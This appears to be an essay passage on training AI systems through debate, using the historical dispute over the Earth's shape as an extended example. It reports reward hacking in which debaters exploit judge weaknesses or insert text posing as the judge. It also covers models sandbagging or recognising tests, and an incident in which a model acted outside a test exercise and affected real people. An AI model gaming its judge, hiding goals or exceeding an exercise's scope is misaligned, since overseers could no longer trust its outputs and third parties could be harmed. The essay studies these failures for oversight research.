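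Carro, Rahman, Elasky and their colleagues all used debaters that weren't trained to win, but debate is meant to be a training method. A system rewarded for convincing the judge may learn what mistakes the judge tends to make and exploit them, which researchers call judge hacking.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained one system to play both a proposer, which solves mathematics problems, and a critic, which is rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. The solutions improved during training, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In debates with more turns, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These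 results come from a single set of training runs, so they may not be typical.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success at Google DeepMind with a stronger system and harder mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that did not change during training. When they trained the system without a critic, it learned to insert comments into its solutions, posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

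With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the system using the true answers. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

The two-point gain is small, but accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. That matters more, because on a problem without a known answer nobody could tell when to stop training.

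This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although in a separate test the same model learned to recognise correct solutions well. Recognising that a solution is wrong is evidently easier than convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

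Other work leaves it unclear how much the opponent contributes. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that longer debates made judges harder to exploit, but that improving both sides worked no better than improving the proposer against a fixed critic. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a new version of the 2018 experiment in which debaters reveal parts of an image. As the debaters became more capable, a fixed judge's performance held steady in debate but fell with a single adviser. Yet debate did only slightly better than combining that judge's verdicts on several random selections of the image. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained systems on prover-estimator debate. The systems learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, rather than playing honestly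 as the theory predicts.

### Would a jury help?

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that progress in supervising AI depends on making human judgement more reliable, and they list bias and limited attention among the obstacles. In a separate 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed replacing the single judge with a diverse jury. A trick that works on one juror may fail on others who make different mistakes.

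Carro and colleagues sorted people who had already read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two groups each time. The improvement from before to after the debate was significant with both methods (p = 0.028).

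If three jurors judge independently and each is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

q² × (3 − 2q).

For q = 60% this gives about 65%, but for q = 44% it gives about 41%. So a jury raises accuracy when its members are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. In the groups where most people started with the wrong general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

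Letting people discuss the debate before answering again made no real difference to their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion could harm juries made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022) when they had to agree. When they didn't have to agree, a lone juror with the right general belief gave up a correct answer more often than a lone juror with the wrong belief adopted one. In panels of seven that combined different AI models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), but nobody has yet tested whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

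*SLMJury* (2026) shows how little a jury adds if its members make the same mistakes. Its AI judges marked answers rather than debates, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 points more than the best single judge. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the variance of their average error is

ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)r].

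If three judges make independent errors, the variance of their average error is a third of the variance for one judge. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, it is still 87%. Judges who share a misconception tend to err in the same direction, like surveyors who use the same faulty table of star positions, and averaging their verdicts doesn't remove that shared error.

### The experimenters already had the answers

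All of these studies used questions with known answers because the researchers needed them to score the judges. Scientists or journalists had already published the answers used in the experiments with people. The debater defending the correct answer could cite real events, such as Concorde's first commercial flights, while the opponent had to deny them or explain them away. These experiments show that a debate can pass on a settled answer to someone who doesn't know it, but not that it can settle a question on which the experts disagree.

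The answer counted as correct can itself be doubtful. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and did not have specialists check them. They count it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and as false that nobody has done this yet. A careful judge might ask what counts as an organ, since printing a piece of living tissue is much easier than printing a working kidney.

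The experiments on mathematics, code and logic resemble open questions more closely, because the debaters had to work out the answers themselves. But the problems still had definite answers, the judge had all the information needed to find them, and no one had to decide whether to trust an instrument. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer.

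Scoring only the final verdict also misses cases where a judge reaches the correct verdict for bad reasons. A judge who believed Maupertuis in 1737 would have counted as a success in these experiments, even though the Lapland measurement had a large error.

Researchers could make debates more like real disputes by choosing experiments whose results nobody has seen yet and scoring the judges when the results come out. The debaters could not rely on a published answer, but the method would still work only for disputes that a later result settles.

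## What should a debate judge do when no decisive test exists?

The experiments with debate judges used questions that someone could already answer. Debate would be most useful on questions nobody can answer yet, but the judge may be unable to check the final claim in those debates. The Earth dispute shows what a judge could have done at three points. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the Earth is flattened, as Alice says, or elongated, as Bob says. They know everything that astronomers in Paris knew at the time, but they can't measure anything, and the judge sees only what they write.

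### Ruling in 1738

In the summer of 1738, Alice's best evidence is Maupertuis's degree of latitude in Lapland, which is nearly 400 toises longer than Picard's near Paris. Bob has the Cassinis' survey of France, in which the northern degree was 137 toises shorter than the southern one. He also has four measurements of degrees of longitude that favour an elongated Earth, and he points out that Maupertuis never reversed the sector.

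A good debate would make each side work out how wrong the other's survey must be. For Lapland to point in the wrong direction, its latitudes must be off by about 23 arc-seconds. In the French survey, each arc-second of error in the northern arc changes the degree by about 7 toises, so that survey must be off by

137 ÷ 7 ≈ 20 arc-seconds.

Judging by the size of the error alone, the two surveys are about equally hard to dismiss, so Alice has to win on the quality of the measurements. Maupertuis's party used the same excellent instrument at both ends of the line, and two stars gave angles within 3.5 arc-seconds of each other. The Cassinis used different instruments at the two ends of France, one of them with a known fault. Bob's longitude measurements also disagree with one another by hundreds of toises. In addition, the Earth's spin gives a reason to expect flattening.

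Suppose the judge starts from even odds that the Earth is flattened, and gives the Lapland survey a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way and the French survey a 30% chance. Both percentages are invented. The Lapland result multiplies the odds of flattening by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the French result divides them by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3. That leaves odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a 79% probability. A judge who trusted both surveys equally would stay at 50%. "Probably flattened" is a fair verdict in 1738, but a firmer one would ignore that at least one careful survey by experts had gone badly wrong.

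### Ruling in 1740 and 1744

By the end of 1740, Cassini de Thury has resurveyed France and found the northern degree about 33 toises longer than the southern one. Bob can fairly reply that an error of five arc-seconds in the northern arc would wipe out that difference. On its own, the new survey is modest evidence for flattening. But it also removes Bob's best evidence, because he can hardly keep relying on the old survey now that the family that made it has replaced it.

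If the judge drops the old survey and gives the new one a 20% chance of pointing the wrong way, the odds become 9 × 4 = 36 to 1. The judge who trusted both surveys equally in 1738 gets the same odds, since the two judges disagreed only about the old survey, which no longer counts.

The Peru result arrives in November 1744. The degree there is about 340 toises shorter than the one near Paris, and because the arc covers three degrees, each arc-second of error changes the measured length of a degree by only about 5 toises. Bob now has to assume an error of more than 60 arc-seconds in Peru, as well as separate errors in Lapland and France.

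| End of year | New measurement | Error that would cancel it | Odds on flattening | Justified verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1738 | Lapland | 23 arc-seconds | 3.9 to 1 (79%) | Probably flattened |
| 1740 | France again | 5 arc-seconds | 36 to 1 (97%) | Flattened, unless the surveys share a fault |
| 1744 | Peru | over 60 arc-seconds | 684 to 1 (over 99%) | Flattened |

The last row gives Peru a 5% chance of pointing the wrong way, and all the figures assume that the surveys' errors are independent.

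Arguing seems to have changed the odds much less than measuring did. If the debate of 1738 persuaded the judge to trust the old French survey less than the Lapland one, it might have raised the odds from even to about 4 to 1. The measurements of the next six years multiplied them by about another 180. Other guesses would change these numbers, but a judge in 1738 could not have learned from any argument whether the sector's zero had moved on the journey.

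That judge could still have said what to measure next. Jacques Cassini's ellipse implied that the northern degree in France should be about 130 toises shorter than the southern one, while Newton's figure implied that it should be about 50 toises longer. This difference amounted to roughly 26 arc-seconds in the northern arc, so a new survey with a good instrument could distinguish between the two shapes without another journey to the Arctic. Cassini de Thury carried out such a survey within two years.

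### Would an AI concede sooner than Jacques Cassini?

Jacques Cassini defended his family's work until he died. An AI debater has no career to protect, and the same system can argue either side. But if training gives it a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, giving up is never better than trying one more excuse, however weak.

The rules could reward concessions. If a win scores 1, a loss 0 and a concession 0.2, a debater should concede whenever it thinks it has less than a 20% chance of winning. But this is its chance of persuading the judge, which may be very different from its chance of being right. An honest Alice would concede too if the judge greatly admired the Cassinis. Rewarding concessions therefore works well only if the judge is already fairly good.

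*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives further reasons to expect trained systems to be harder to judge than people. It argues that training pushes AI systems that do safety research towards the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that systems sharing weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Both points seem to apply to debaters. Some have already learned in training to exploit a judge's mistakes, and if Alice and Bob are copies of one system, they may both overlook the same fault in a survey. A forum version of the paper adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. The judge of 1740 would have this difficulty if the Lapland and French surveys shared a fault.

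Human rivals can also gather new evidence. Cassini de Thury went back into the field and asked the Academy to send witnesses. Even an honest debater can do neither if it is confined to a transcript.

### Making retreats harder

One response is to make both debaters say beforehand what would count against them, as rivals do in an adversarial collaboration. This is easier with AI debaters in one way, because people can save copies of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a forum post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI systems, proposes saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and resetting it after each question. The post uses Cliff for another purpose, but a judge could also save a copy of Bob before the French resurvey and ask it what result would count against an elongated Earth, so that Bob could not later deny having given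 that answer.

A debater trained to win would probably learn to commit to as little as possible. Binding commitments can also make the honest side lose. If the Lapland error had been in the opposite direction and Alice had promised to accept the result, she would have had to concede even though she was right.

The judge could instead accept only doubts that are specific and checkable, which would rule out "Someone will find the mistake." But this would also rule out Bob's complaint about the sector, which was very specific but which nobody could check by 1738. If Leinberg's reconstruction is right, the judge would then have dismissed the largest error in the survey. It seems better to let Bob raise the doubt but make him state how big the fault must be to support his case. He needs 23 arc-seconds, and all the faults that Leinberg later reconstructed add up to less than 13. Even under this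 rule, the judge has to leave some room for faults whose size no one can state, since nobody in 1738 could have said how far the plumb line tilted in Lapland.

The same forum post has a more formal way to allow for errors by the human judge. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then change the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make.

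It is hard to decide what ε should be a fraction of. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, yet a debate between trained systems could consist almost entirely of questions from that 1%. A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem. If the fraction covers all possible questions, those that bear on a particular dispute are a tiny share, so Bob could reject everything the judge believes about surveying and still have most of his allowance left. The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The respondent said that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Alternatively, people could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, though the respondent admitted that this method is based on what is practical and not on what is safe.

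### Answers short of a verdict

A judge in 1738 could have given a probability instead of naming a winner, so that people could decide how sure they needed to be. A globe-maker might act on 79%, while a company deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous system should not.

But a probability doesn't show what evidence it rests on. A judge who knows nothing about the Earth might say 50%, and so might one who knows of two excellent surveys that contradict each other. The second judge also knows that finding the fault in one survey would settle much of the dispute. Probabilities are also hard to use in training, because nobody can score them until the answer is known.

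The judge could commission a test, which would have worked best in the Earth dispute but is slow and sometimes expensive. The expedition to Peru left in 1735, and its results reached the Academy more than nine years later. A debater who expects to lose also has a reason to ask for the slowest test available. The judge could reduce this problem by asking both sides for the quickest and cheapest measurement on which their predictions clearly differ, though nobody seems to have tried training debaters to do this.

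A judge can abstain when no decisive test exists. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that prover-estimator debate returns no answer when a question fails the stability condition, which keeps it safe but makes it less useful. However, if a draw counts as half a win for each side, a debater with a one in five chance of winning has an incentive to confuse matters until the judge gives up. Abstaining also favors the status quo, for example when a company keeps running the system while it waits for an answer.

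The most cautious option is to use debate only for questions that divide into parts people can check. Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to questions about AI research and leave out value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased there. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. These limits may exclude many of the questions people most need help with. Buhl and colleagues point out that even in AI research, a good researcher's sense of which project will work may come from long experience and be hard to defend step by step.

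### Could debate support a case for safety?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an isolated datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, then sends out a research paper. Its developers train it through debate and keep training it while it works. The case rests on four claims:

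1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent will not become much less accurate once it is in use.
4. The few errors that remain can't cause a disaster.

The fourth claim limits the proposal to settings where serious harm requires many bad actions. If an agent takes a thousand actions per run and one in a thousand is bad, it will take about one bad action per run. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, the agent is unlikely to succeed unless it can concentrate them in one run or coordinate between runs. The developers reset the datacentre for each run to make that harder.

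As a final check, a version of the system trained for this purpose debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 70% chance of missing a false claim, ten debates would all miss it about 3% of the time. But if the judge cannot recognize a certain kind of error, all ten may miss it for the same reason.

Buhl and colleagues argue for the second claim by comparing debate with an imaginary process, M, that sets out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges consider them all. M would take far too much computation to run, and debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers with less. The Earth dispute suggests a limit to this standard, because in 1738 M's judges could have considered every argument about Maupertuis's sector without finding out whether its zero had moved.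 The sketch partly avoids this problem because its agent can sometimes collect the missing evidence by running experiments in the datacentre.

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. They also don't know how to show that a system is not holding back in training, for instance by avoiding good counterarguments so that people don't learn about them.

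*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case for borrowing its name from industries with long experience of dangerous equipment while departing from their methods. Those industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life, which work on AI alignment rarely does. A debate judge should likewise say when a verdict needs to be reviewed, because the right verdict can change, as it did on the Earth's shape between 1738 and 1740.

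### Is the model misaligned?

Whether an AI system is misaligned is now a question of this kind. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with those its developers intended, and a capable one might hide its goals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass the tests.

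A recent incident shows the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

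A test on which both explanations predict good behaviour is not a crucial experiment. Suppose a misaligned model recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves well in those, and misbehaves half the time in the rest. Its chance of passing n tests is

(1 − (1 − r)/2)ⁿ.

Suppose a misaligned model passes every test it recognises and half of those it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, it has almost no chance of passing 100. If it recognises 99%, it passes all 100 about 61% of the time. If an aligned model always passes, then passing all 100 favours alignment by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The judge therefore needs to know r, the fraction of tests a misaligned model would recognise, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

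Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case that the risk from misalignment is low into eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

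Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

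A good model for a debate judge is to give separate verdicts on a conclusion and on the argument for it. METR had done the same in May, when it assessed the risk of AI automating research and development in its review of an earlier Anthropic report. METR agreed, based on evidence that had appeared since the report, that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Similarly, a judge of the Earth dispute in 1738 could have ruled that the Earth was probably flattened but that the Lapland survey did not establish this.

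A debate could show which of the eight claims the conclusion depends on most. A good opponent should find points like Jurkovic and colleagues' about limited capabilities, which means that the verdict may no longer hold as models improve. A debate could also concentrate on the weakest claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's analysis, finds Anthropic's arguments unsatisfying for the claims that it has considered the important threats and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Debaters could also catch simple mistakes. In the May review, for example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

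Debate could help less when people outside the company can't see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question. Debaters with access could describe such evidence, but a judge without access couldn't check their descriptions. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access alone might not settle an argument about it.

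A debate also could not reveal how often a model recognises tests if nobody has measured that. The debaters may have a stake in the answer, too. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If Claude had a hidden goal, it might leave out the objection that would expose that goal, and in a debate between two copies of Claude, both could leave it out.

A judge today could reasonably rule that the risk is probably low while the models' capabilities are limited, that the evidence does not rule out misalignment, and that the next step is to measure how well the tests detect it. One way is to deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether testers notice the misalignment without being told about it. If they miss it, their failure to find misalignment in other models is only weak evidence that those models are aligned. If they catch it, a sceptic can object that planted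 misalignment may be easier to find than the kind that arises by accident. Harry Collins made the same objection to the pulses that Joseph Weber's critics used to calibrate their gravitational-wave detectors. Those critics partly answered it by also searching for other kinds of signal, and testers could likewise plant several kinds of misalignment.
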